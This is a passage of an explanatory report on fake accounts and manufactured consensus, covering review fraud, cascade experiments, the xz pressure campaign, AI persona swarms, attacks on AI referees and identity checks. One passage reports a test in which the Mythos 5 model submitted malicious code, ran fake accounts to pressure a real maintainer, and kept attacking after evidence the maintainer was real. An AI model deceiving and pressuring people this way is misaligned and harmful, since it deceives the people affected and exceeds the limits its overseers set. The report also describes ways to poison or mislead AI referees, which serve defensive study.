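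extra sales. With a commission of 8%, average American sales tax and a fee of 2.9%, this becomes (1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08). Suppose two products both sell for $25. One costs $15 to make, so a fake review costs its seller about $19 and needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for itself. The other costs $20 to make and needs 8.1. If the second product is better because it costs more to make, fake reviews are more profitable for the worse one. The same reasoning explains why sellers seldom buy bad reviews for competitors this way: they would have to pay a competitor the full price, and many other sellers would share the benefit.

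After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, while the number of reviews and the product's sales rank stayed higher for more than a month. This alone does not show that the reviews increased sales, because sellers tended to start recruiting when sales were falling and might have cut prices or advertised at the same time.

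Amazon provided a better test when it deleted a large number of reviews over a short period. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions missed most of the benefit but were otherwise similar to products whose sellers bought them at other times. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio compared the two groups and concluded that fake reviews caused a large increase in sales. Sales fell significantly once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers.

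After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products. The one-star reviews also focused more on poor quality, which suggests that buyers had expected something better. These findings count against an argument by some economists that fake reviews might do little harm. They argued that if good sellers buy more fake reviews than bad ones, as can happen with advertising, the reviews could help shoppers find good new products that nobody has reviewed yet.

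Amazon eventually deleted about half of all reviews for these products, and it seems to have chosen well. But it took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, and by then the seller had already made the extra sales.

### Laws against fake reviews

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, unanimously adopted a rule on reviews, according to *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (Gennaro, 2025). The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC had already brought cases over fake reviews, including one in 2019 against a company that bought fake Amazon reviews, but the rule made it easier to seek fines.

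National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six practices that the rule prohibits:

- writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist, who have not used the product, or who misrepresent their experience
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without saying who they are
- running a supposedly independent review site that the company controls
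- suppressing bad reviews by intimidation, or hiding them while implying that the rest are representative
- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes

The refunds in the Facebook groups fall under the second prohibition because the reviewer has to give five stars. The last prohibition might also cover GitHub stars, but the first cases under the rule did not test this.

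Enforcement began slowly, with warning letters that the FTC sent to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that the letters were not findings of liability. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children grow taller. It alleged that the company rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and used invented social media profiles to praise the product. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised nonexistent local repair businesses and gave them fake five-star reviews.

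The maximum penalty at the time of the letters was $53,088 per violation. If a fake review earned a seller $50, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full penalty for it would wipe out the expected profit. But there have been so few public cases that a seller may reasonably think the chance is smaller, and courts can impose less than the maximum.

British and European law also puts duties on the sites that display reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires these sites to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. In the European Union, rules that have applied since May 2022 forbid businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews, and from claiming that reviews come from real customers without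 taking reasonable steps to check.

Duties on review sites matter because regulators have difficulty reaching many sellers in other countries. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied. Of those products, 84% came from sellers in mainland China.

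## How false support sways the people who see it

Fake support changes a score, and real people then respond to the changed score with real support, which remains after the fakes are gone. When Amazon deletes a fake five-star review, it removes that rating from the product's average, but by then some shoppers have bought the product because of the review and posted genuine reviews. The method is much older than online ratings. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions claques, who take money to applaud or heckle in theatres, and shill bidders, who push up auction prices with false bids.

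### Why a sensible person may follow the crowd

Copying other people can be reasonable. A full restaurant in an unfamiliar city is some evidence that the food is good. In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this reasoning can lead a whole population to make the wrong choice. In an *information cascade*, earlier choices outweigh each newcomer's own knowledge, so newcomers stop acting on it.

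Suppose one of two programs, A and B, is better, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. Each newcomer tries both briefly and forms an impression that is right two times out of three. Newcomers choose one at a time and see the earlier choices, but not the impressions behind them. If the evidence is balanced, they trust their own impression. An impression for A doubles the odds that A is better, and one for B halves them.

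| Person | Own impression | Earlier choices | Odds that A is better | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 2 to 1 | A |
| 2 | A | A | 4 to 1 | A |
| 3 | B | A, A | 2 to 1 | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | 2 to 1 | A |

The third person preferred B but rationally chooses A. The fourth can work out that the third would have chosen A in any case, so the third's choice adds no information. The fourth and everyone afterwards are therefore in the same position as the third.

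If B is better, the first two people are both misled one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two people start over. The crowd therefore settles on the worse program 20% of the time, however large it grows. A majority vote among 101 people who each reported their own impression would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can make the worse program win with just two fake users who choose it first. Everyone who believes them will follow, and the failure rate rises from 20% to 100%. If the site later deletes the two fakes, the record still shows that all the real users chose the worse program, and a newcomer cannot tell that none of them acted on their own impression.

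Suspicion is a defence. Let f be the chance that the first two choices are fake and would have favoured A whichever program was better. A newcomer who prefers B should still follow them only if

[f + (1 − f) · 4/9] / [f + (1 − f) · 1/9] > 2

which holds when f is below 2/11, or about 18%. The threshold changes with the accuracy of people's impressions but never exceeds 20%. A fairly modest suspicion is therefore enough to stop this cascade, though it also makes people ignore early choices that were honest and informative.

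### Experiments with planted votes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single false vote on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an up-vote or a down-vote and left the rest alone. The first reader to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first reader of an untouched one. By the end, the comments given a false up-vote had scores 25% higher on average. Some readers seem to have changed their opinion. Others voted who might not have otherwise, and most votes on the site were positive anyway. The effect varied with the topic and with whether readers regarded the commenter as a friend or an enemy.

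False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but even more up-votes from readers who disagreed. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to correct it. On a site like this one, an attacker would therefore do better to promote a comment than to vote down a rival's.

Voting on a comment takes little effort, and readers may not think hard about it. Downloading a song is closer to a real choice. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

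The download counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site also sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs still rarely did badly. Repeating the experiment with a quite different pool of participants gave similar results.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts replaced those true counts with false ones in an experiment with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the chart in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the chart led them to songs they didn't like.

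### How far popular mistakes correct themselves

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that false popularity usually does not reinforce itself. If it did, a single burst of fakes could settle a ranking permanently. A worse option stays ahead only if the share of newcomers who choose it is at least as large as the share of people who appear to have chosen it already. If 90% seem to have chosen it but only 77% of newcomers do, its lead shrinks, the next newcomers see a weaker signal, and its lead shrinks again.

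Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies and found this pattern in all of them. The table gives some of the results. Where people could support both options, the last column is the promoted option's share of the two options' combined support.

| Experiment | Apparent earlier support | Later support |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of lines, after everyone else gave the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
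| The same, with one person giving the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from, after most people guessed wrongly | 90% | 77% |
| Signing petitions with over a million signatures or fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Funding projects that started with four donations or one | 80% | 66% |
| Rating a wine spoiled with vinegar above an ordinary one | 88% | 17% |

The urn experiment is the closest to the cascade example. Participants were paid for correct guesses and in theory should have followed the crowd, but they relied on their own draws more than was strictly rational. Their guesses therefore gave later participants information that a cascade would have hidden.

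In the music worlds with true counts, van de Rijt compared the first half of the downloads with the second. When the songs appeared in random order, the correlation between a song's popularity and its quality (measured by downloads among visitors who saw no counts) rose from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81. Visitors choosing without counts would have produced a correlation of about 0.79. When the site sorted songs by popularity, the correlation rose in seven worlds but fell in the eighth, from 0.52 to 0.46. In the upside-down charts, the original favourite had already caught up with the song that replaced it, with 75 downloads to 74 among the later participants in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

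Most of these experiments ended before the correction was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer one, in which 5,068 people chose between two options in seven categories, including wallpaper, music and ideas for helping the environment. Among participants who couldn't see other people's choices, 31% to 41% picked the less popular option. Other participants saw false counts that gave this option about 93% of the earlier choices. The first hundred of them picked it roughly half the time, but later participants preferred the other option, and the false lead disappeared in all seven categories.

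The result was different in another version of the experiment, where popularity also determined what people could see. Participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, so they had just one option if both had chosen the same one. In this version, the weaker option stayed ahead in two of the seven categories. Recommendation lists and trending pages work more like this version, because people may never see an item that isn't listed. This difference may also help explain why fake stars on GitHub attracted real ones for less than two months, since they seldom put a repository on the trending page.

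"Quality" in this research means only what most people choose when they can't see other people's choices, so correction returns a crowd to its original preference, which may be wrong. Van de Rijt also points out that someone who can manipulate the counts may profit before the correction happens. A seller keeps the money already made if the product later falls in the ranking, and a rejected paper stays rejected even when opinion changes.

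### After the fakes are gone

The speed of the correction depends on how many fakes there are and when the site removes them. Suppose that 40% of people would choose A over B if they saw no counts, and that, as in an example of van de Rijt's, people choose A with a probability halfway between their natural preference and the displayed share. An attacker starts with 100 fake votes for A. After N votes, including the fakes, A's displayed share is on average about

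0.4 + 0.6 × √(100/N)

After the first 100 real people vote, A has 165 of the 200 votes, or 82%. Those 100 people split 65 to 35 in favour of A, but would have split 40 to 60 in favour of B without the fakes. Deleting all 100 fakes at that point still leaves A well ahead, and it takes roughly another 520 real votes for B to draw level. If the site never deletes the fakes, the displayed counts become equal only after about 3,500 real votes.

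Removing fakes is worth doing, and much more so if it happens early, but it does not immediately restore the ranking that would have existed without them. A site could restore that ranking sooner by also discounting the real votes cast while the fakes were visible, but this would penalize honest voters, many of whom would have voted the same way regardless. ICLR accepted a similar trade-off when it reset its review scores after the OpenReview leak.

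### Pressure on one person

A crowd can correct itself because many people choose, and some of them disagree. When one person decides, a few fake accounts may be enough to sway the decision, and the attacker doesn't need to change any score.

The best-known case concerns xz, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Several apparently unconnected accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who maintained it to share control. According to 404 Media, part of their argument was that the maintainer was letting the community down by releasing too few updates. A helpful contributor then gained control and eventually inserted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. An engineer discovered it in 2024. Many people suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to whoever planted it. The maintainer could easily have taken each account for a separate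 user and overestimated how many people were unhappy.

After the discovery, Hans-Christoph Steiner, a developer of the Android app store F-Droid, recalled a similar attempt about three years earlier. A new contributor offered a search improvement that users had often requested, and unfamiliar accounts urged the project to accept it. The code contained a security flaw. In both cases, the accounts pressed for something that real users might well have wanted, so the demand was hard to recognise as false.

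An AI model has since tried the same tactic. In a July 2026 test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had told the model to deceive people, but the testers had given it internet access and disabled filters against misuse. The case shows that a model can adopt this tactic without being told to, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

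It is also unclear what the model believed about its target. It sometimes described the people it was pressuring as part of the exercise. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later simulations, the model kept attacking when researchers added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

The fake supporters failed because people examined the code itself. According to iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, a student who had spotted the attack learned only later that the opponent in the argument was an AI agent. Its persona apparently passed for a human hacker, but it didn't persuade anyone to accept the code. A second honest opinion may also help a maintainer under pressure. In the line-judging experiment, hearing one correct answer reduced agreement with the false majority from 37% to 9%,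 although judging a line is far easier than judging what a community of users wants.

### Personas run by AI

The xz campaign used only a handful of identities, and the attacker spent years earning trust. In a Science article published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could make such deception possible on a far larger scale. They describe groups of AI agents that join online communities, imitate their members and adapt to the reactions they get. The agents spread a story through separate communities to manufacture what Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus", a term Newton quotes. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes consistent stories across thousands of accounts.

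Language models can plausibly save the operators of fake accounts a lot of labour. If an operator wants 1,000 accounts to write ten different comments each per week, and each comment takes two minutes, the work takes about 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time writers. A language model can write the comments for very little money and keep track of what each persona has said before.

AI helps less with the operator's other tasks, which are obtaining the accounts, giving them a plausible history and getting real people to notice them. AI agents can build up histories for many accounts at once, but if an account has to be three years old, the operator must either wait three years or buy or steal an old one. Separate agents may need less supervision than human helpers would. In a small example from the UK institute's test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents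 in later runs found and used them. No human organised this coordination, though the agents were all working on the same task.

The article's argument about whether such a swarm would change many people's minds is mainly a forecast. The voting and music experiments showed that false numbers can change what people click on, rate and download, but they did not use invented people who argue, make friends and answer objections over several months. The UK test did use invented people, but their attempt at persuasion failed. None of these studies measured how far a swarm could shift public opinion or an election.

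Van de Rijt's results give some reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts, since even an apparent majority of 93% did not last. But the participants could compare two pictures or two songs for themselves. People who read about a distant war or a new vaccine often have little evidence of their own, and a swarm could try to supply false evidence by having different personas report the same invented experience. It might also get its posts into more people's feeds, and in van de Rijt's experiment false popularity lasted when exposure was restricted.

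Widespread suspicion of AI personas would weaken their influence, as in the cascade example, but it would also make real agreement less convincing. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* says that effective responses should look for statistically unlikely agreement and reduce the rewards for fake engagement. Looking for unlikely agreement has the same problem as searching for review rings and citation cartels, because members of a genuine movement also repeat one another's arguments and act at the same time. Language models that act as judges may also follow a false majority.

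## What happens when the referee is an AI model

An AI referee is a language model that reviews or scores a paper, alone or alongside human reviewers. A collusion ring cannot offer the model a favour in return for a good review, but an attacker with many accounts might be able to change what the model reads about the paper's subject.

### Where AI referees work now

In the largest deployment so far, the AI only advises people. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Senior committee members could read them before deciding which papers went on to the second round,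 but AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) to leave all decisions to humans. In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of responding reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with AI reviews and summaries, again without ratings.

Other systems screen papers or referee them. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists programs that check a manuscript's statistics, references or overlap with published text before full review. It also mentions the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which planned in 2025 to use AI as both main author and referee.

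Human reviewers also consult language models on their own, so a model can influence a score even at a conference that has no official AI referee. ICML had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, one banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish a review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy at random and found almost no difference in scores or decisions. But in a survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The two groups' use of models therefore differed less than the policies required.

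### The case for an AI referee

A language model has no paper of its own under review and no promotion to win, so a ring has little to offer it. A ring also cannot arrange for a friendly AI referee if every paper gets the same one. Language models can still collude, as they did in the simulated conferences described earlier, where researchers had put them in rings.

Adding an honest AI score to the panel would help only a little. In the earlier example, one ally among four referees raised a paper's average from 5.0 to 6.25, and a fifth score of 5 from an AI referee would lower it only to 6.0. The AI referee would probably help more by raising a specific objection that the chair can check.

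AI referees can test some claims directly. AAAI's system, for example, could run code to check calculations. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then criticised and revised its own draft review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2, but also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues. Nearly half of the responding reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught. The people who chose to answer may not be typical.

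In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they used one AI model to judge another's reviews, and that the editors who also compared the reviews had not read the papers as closely as a referee would. King and Worthington cite two earlier studies with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were by AI, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

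Results on finding errors also conflict. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a system built to study a manuscript closely before reviewing it was good at finding contradictions that researchers had inserted into conference papers, but could still be manipulated. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. System design may explain part of the difference. Biswas and colleagues found that their multi-stage system detected many more weaknesses than a model that was simply asked for a review.

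A referee can check a calculation by rerunning it, regardless of how often the paper is cited, but cannot judge the paper's importance that way. AAAI's system searched the web when it assessed significance, so a manufactured consensus in the literature could influence the review at that stage.

### A manufactured field

Wang and colleagues classify twelve attacks on AI referees by the part of the process they target, from the model's training data to the exchange between referee and author. They report practical evidence for seven and consider the other five feasible only in theory. The best-known attack, hiding instructions to the model in a paper's text, needs no false accounts. Malicious collusion, which does need them, is one of the five theoretical attacks, and they rate it as moderately difficult to carry out and fairly easy to notice.

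In one version, an attacker controls a network of accounts that submit papers and reviews citing one another. Together, these papers and reviews look like a growing field of research. The attacker presents the target paper as a central contribution to that field, and the AI referee overestimates the paper's importance.

In the other version, the accounts flood a real topic with weak or fabricated papers, so that honest papers look redundant. This works only if the system balances topics or compares similar submissions. Suppose it reserves 20 places for a topic, and 40 equally good honest papers compete for them. If the accounts add 40 fakes that the system cannot tell from the honest papers, each honest paper's chance falls from a half to a quarter. AAAI's AI referee reviewed each paper separately and gave no ranking, so flooding would have had little direct effect on it.

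The false field succeeds only if an index lists the fake papers and the AI referee finds them. The model must then treat them as credible and raise its assessment enough to change the decision.

### Getting fake papers in front of the referee

Getting the papers listed is the easiest step. In the experiment described earlier, three of four preprint servers accepted articles written by ChatGPT, and Google Scholar counted the references in those articles.

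Whether an AI referee finds fake papers depends on how it searches. The instructions for AAAI's system restricted its references to work published at relevant venues. A model that follows such an instruction will exclude fake preprints, but not the fake papers that paper mills have placed in journals and conference proceedings.

Search results are also easiest to fill with fakes on subjects with few papers, just as items with few ratings are the easiest to promote in a recommender system. Suppose a search returns ten papers on a subject and cannot tell genuine papers from fakes. If the subject has five genuine papers and an attacker adds ten fakes, six or seven of the results will be fake on average. If it has 1,000 genuine papers, usually none of the ten fakes will appear.

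Fake papers might also enter the data used to train a future model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents could compromise models of different sizes, but they know of no confirmed attack on collections of academic papers. They still classify data contamination as an attack supported by evidence, based on their own experiment, which did not change a training set or a search index.

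### Majorities, citations and authority

Fake papers may not influence a model even if it finds them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how AI judges respond to irrelevant cues. The judges compared two answers to a question, one of which was known to be better. In one test, the researchers added a sentence claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

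A judge sometimes changes its verdict even when it sees exactly the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simple repetition

The researchers called a judge biased if the excess was clearly above 5 in 100 verdicts. None of the five language models from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met this threshold, either for claimed majorities or when the researchers attributed the worse answer to a well-known model and the better one to a weaker model. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the alleged 90% majority and dismissed it because popularity does not measure accuracy.

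Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Claimed majorities biased five of them. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much to run as the 2026 language models, so a venue that adopted a decision model to save money could reintroduce a weakness that newer language models have largely lost.

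Invented citations still affected both kinds of judge, though not necessarily to an attacker's advantage. The typical decision model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the researchers attached a false citation to the better answer, and rose to 81% when they attached it to the worse one. These models evidently marked answers down for having the citation. Some of the citations were implausible, so the test does not show whether real ones would have the same effect.

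A manufactured field of fake papers might be more persuasive than either cue, because the papers can report experiments that appear to support the target paper's claims. A sentence about what most people prefer offers no evidence about the answer. The test also used short answers, which a model can judge with little outside information.

### How far the scores moved

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to the false-field scenario. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from the oral presentations, spotlights, posters and rejections. They removed information that could identify the authors and had two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, score each paper from 0 to 10. Then they changed one thing at a time. They imitated poisoned retrieval by adding summaries of related work that portrayed the field as either flourishing or stagnant.

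| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Field described as flourishing | +0.16 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Field described as stagnant | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Paper attributed to a world-leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper attributed to a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Confident reply to criticism, without new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

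The experimenters wrote the summaries and gave them directly to the models, so no fake-account network had to get papers indexed or retrieved. Even so, the benefit of a flourishing field was small. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's increase ran from 0.02 to 0.29, and the study made 16 such comparisons, so a result this close to zero could well be due to chance. GPT 5.1's reaction to a stagnant field is stronger evidence that context can move a score, but an attacker who adds many papers to a field would tend to make it look busy rather than stagnant.

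The prestige labels had a larger effect, especially the unfavourable ones. The researchers put the label in the model's instructions, which an author cannot normally edit, and a conference that hides authors' names would not give the model such a label. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that author identity had little effect on AI reviews, so the effect of the labels may not hold for other models or other ways of presenting the name.

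The largest increase came from a confident reply that contained no new evidence. Any author allowed to answer an AI referee could try this without opening fake accounts. At present, therefore, a manufactured field seems to take more effort and achieve less than such a reply.

### From a score to a decision

A shift of 0.16 changes few decisions. If the AI referee gave one of four equally weighted scores, the shift would raise the paper's average by 0.04 points, about one thirtieth of the 1.25 points that a human ally added in the earlier example. If the AI referee decided alone, the full 0.16 would count, but it would still affect the decision only for papers very close to the cut-off.

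Where AI reviews have no scores, as at AAAI, a false field can affect a decision only by influencing the people who read the reviews. A committee member might read that a paper is central to a fast-growing subject and view it more favorably, or might look up the supporting papers and become suspicious. Wang and colleagues measured only the model's score, so we can't tell from their experiment which reaction is more likely. The same uncertainty applies to a human reviewer at ICML who asks a model to explain the related work.

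### Several models, few independent opinions

A venue might try to protect itself by combining the answers of several AI referees. Copies of one model offer the least protection because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand copies are equivalent to at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent judges.

Shared errors also help an attacker. Suppose a false literature misleads an AI referee 20% of the time. Three independent referees would all be misled in 0.8% of cases, while three copies that always reacted the same way would all be misled in 20%. The copies' unanimous verdict would look like strong evidence.

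Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (If a question has three wrong options, two models that err at random will agree a third of the time.) Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues found that the manipulative prompts that changed the 2026 language models' verdicts were largely the same ones that changed the decision models' verdicts. An attacker could therefore test a trick on a model they can use freely and expect it to work on others.

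The most direct evidence about refereeing comes from *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026). Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human referees about as well as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human referees, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human referees. Even the combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human referees raised.

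According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but not closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI models to decide on the papers. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

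The study used the human reviews as its standard, so some of what it counted as AI error may have been human error. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also gave the models no credit for problems that only they noticed.

Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them, rather than because they share flaws. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found that a typical pair of models agreed far more than chance would predict, but almost all of the excess agreement disappeared after adjusting for question difficulty. A panel of models that fails together on hard papers still gives a false sense of certainty about them. Zinner also found that joint failures rose more than fourfold when the models received severely conflicting instructions, so an attacker might be able to cause such failures.

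How closely models agree also depends on the task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), verdicts from different models correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when the models checked whether a review had mentioned a known, planted error, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged without an answer key whether a criticism was justified. These figures compare the models' verdicts with one another and not with the truth, so models that disagree more may still share errors.

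A panel's agreement also doesn't show how many good papers every model missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with an invented venue where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two both chose 6, and each chose another 30 alone. The second reviewer therefore found 6 of the first reviewer's 36 papers and missed 30, or five for each one it found. If the two err independently, the second should also miss five for each one it found among the good papers that the first missed. It found 30 of those, so there should be 150 more good papers that no reviewer nominated.

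If the models tend to accept the same papers, the estimate of 150 missed papers is too low. The panel has then found at most 44% of the good papers (120 of 270), and a fourth model that accepts similar papers would add few. It would be better for human experts to read a sample of the 800 rejected papers. A random sample of 192 should contain at least 36 that they would have accepted.

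## Checking who is behind an account

If a site could match every account to a separate person, nobody could run Sybil accounts there, although real people could still collude. Douceur argued in 2002 that a large system cannot reliably match accounts to people without help from a trusted authority.

### Why tests are not enough

Douceur's paper uses a model with assumptions that favour the defender. Honest and dishonest participants exchange messages over a shared network, where every honest message reaches everyone within a fixed time and nobody can forge another participant's messages. The participants never meet, so they know one another only by the identities they present. To check whether two identities belong to different participants, a participant can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on already accepted identities to vouch for new ones.

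A direct test has to demand something that two participants can do together but one cannot do alone. For example, the tester can pick a large random number y and ask each identity to find values x and z such that

the last n binary digits of hash(x, y, z) are all 0

A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so participants can only solve the puzzle by trial and error, and each extra zero the puzzle requires doubles the work. The tester can check an answer almost instantly.

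A computational puzzle used to limit fake accounts must be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power. If that participant needs an hour, an attacker with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in the same hour and pass as 50 people. The attacker is limited to 50 identities only if everyone takes the test at once. If the site tests newcomers as they arrive, the attacker can reuse the same computers every hour and have 1,200 identities after a day. Websites gain members one at a time, so they can't easily avoid this problem. Tests of human attention, such as the reCAPTCHA on Arena, have the same weakness, because one person can pass them for one account after another.

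Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can give each identity a large, unique file and keep asking for excerpts, which forces the attacker to keep a file for every fake identity. But each honest participant must also store a file, and the test works only if that file takes up most of their storage space.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten dishonest members can admit as many fakes as they like. One dishonest member with the resources of eleven of the weakest participants can do the same by first passing the direct tests under ten names. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

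Douceur concluded that a system without an authority needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same time, and more participants vouching for an identity than there are dishonest participants. No large system can realistically meet these conditions. Many systems depend implicitly on an authority. Some of Douceur's examples identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A site that checks telephone numbers relies on telephone companies, and a conference that checks university email addresses relies on universities.

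An authority still has to make sure nobody gets two identities, and Douceur did not explain how. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### What each check proves

In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), STM, a trade association of academic publishers, distinguishes confidence that a real person controls an account from confidence in what that person claims about their work. A passport supports only the first, and an impressive publication list supports only the second. If a publisher can have just one, STM prefers a verified identity because it makes someone accountable. To stop Sybil accounts, a site also has to know whether the same person already has another account.

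| Check | What it shows | How one person could still hold several accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Personal email address | Somebody can read the inbox | Open more free addresses |
| Institutional email address | The address is on the institution's domain | Create aliases, or borrow or buy addresses |
| Login through the institution | The institution recognises the user | Use stolen logins, or logins at several institutions |
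| Login tied to earlier papers | The user controls the account that submitted them | Build or buy several publication records |
| Vouching | An established researcher accepts the newcomer | Find careless or dishonest vouchers |
| Government document | The user's legal identity | Borrow documents, or reuse one if the site keeps no record |
| Personhood credential | The user is a person approved by a particular issuer | Rent other people's credentials, or use several issuers |

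Most journals remain near the top of this table. In *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, Lloyd (2026) reported in April that most editorial platforms still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity and made few or no other checks. Lloyd, a member of STM's working group on the subject, argues that even small extra costs would hurt paper mills, which depend on creating identities cheaply and in bulk.

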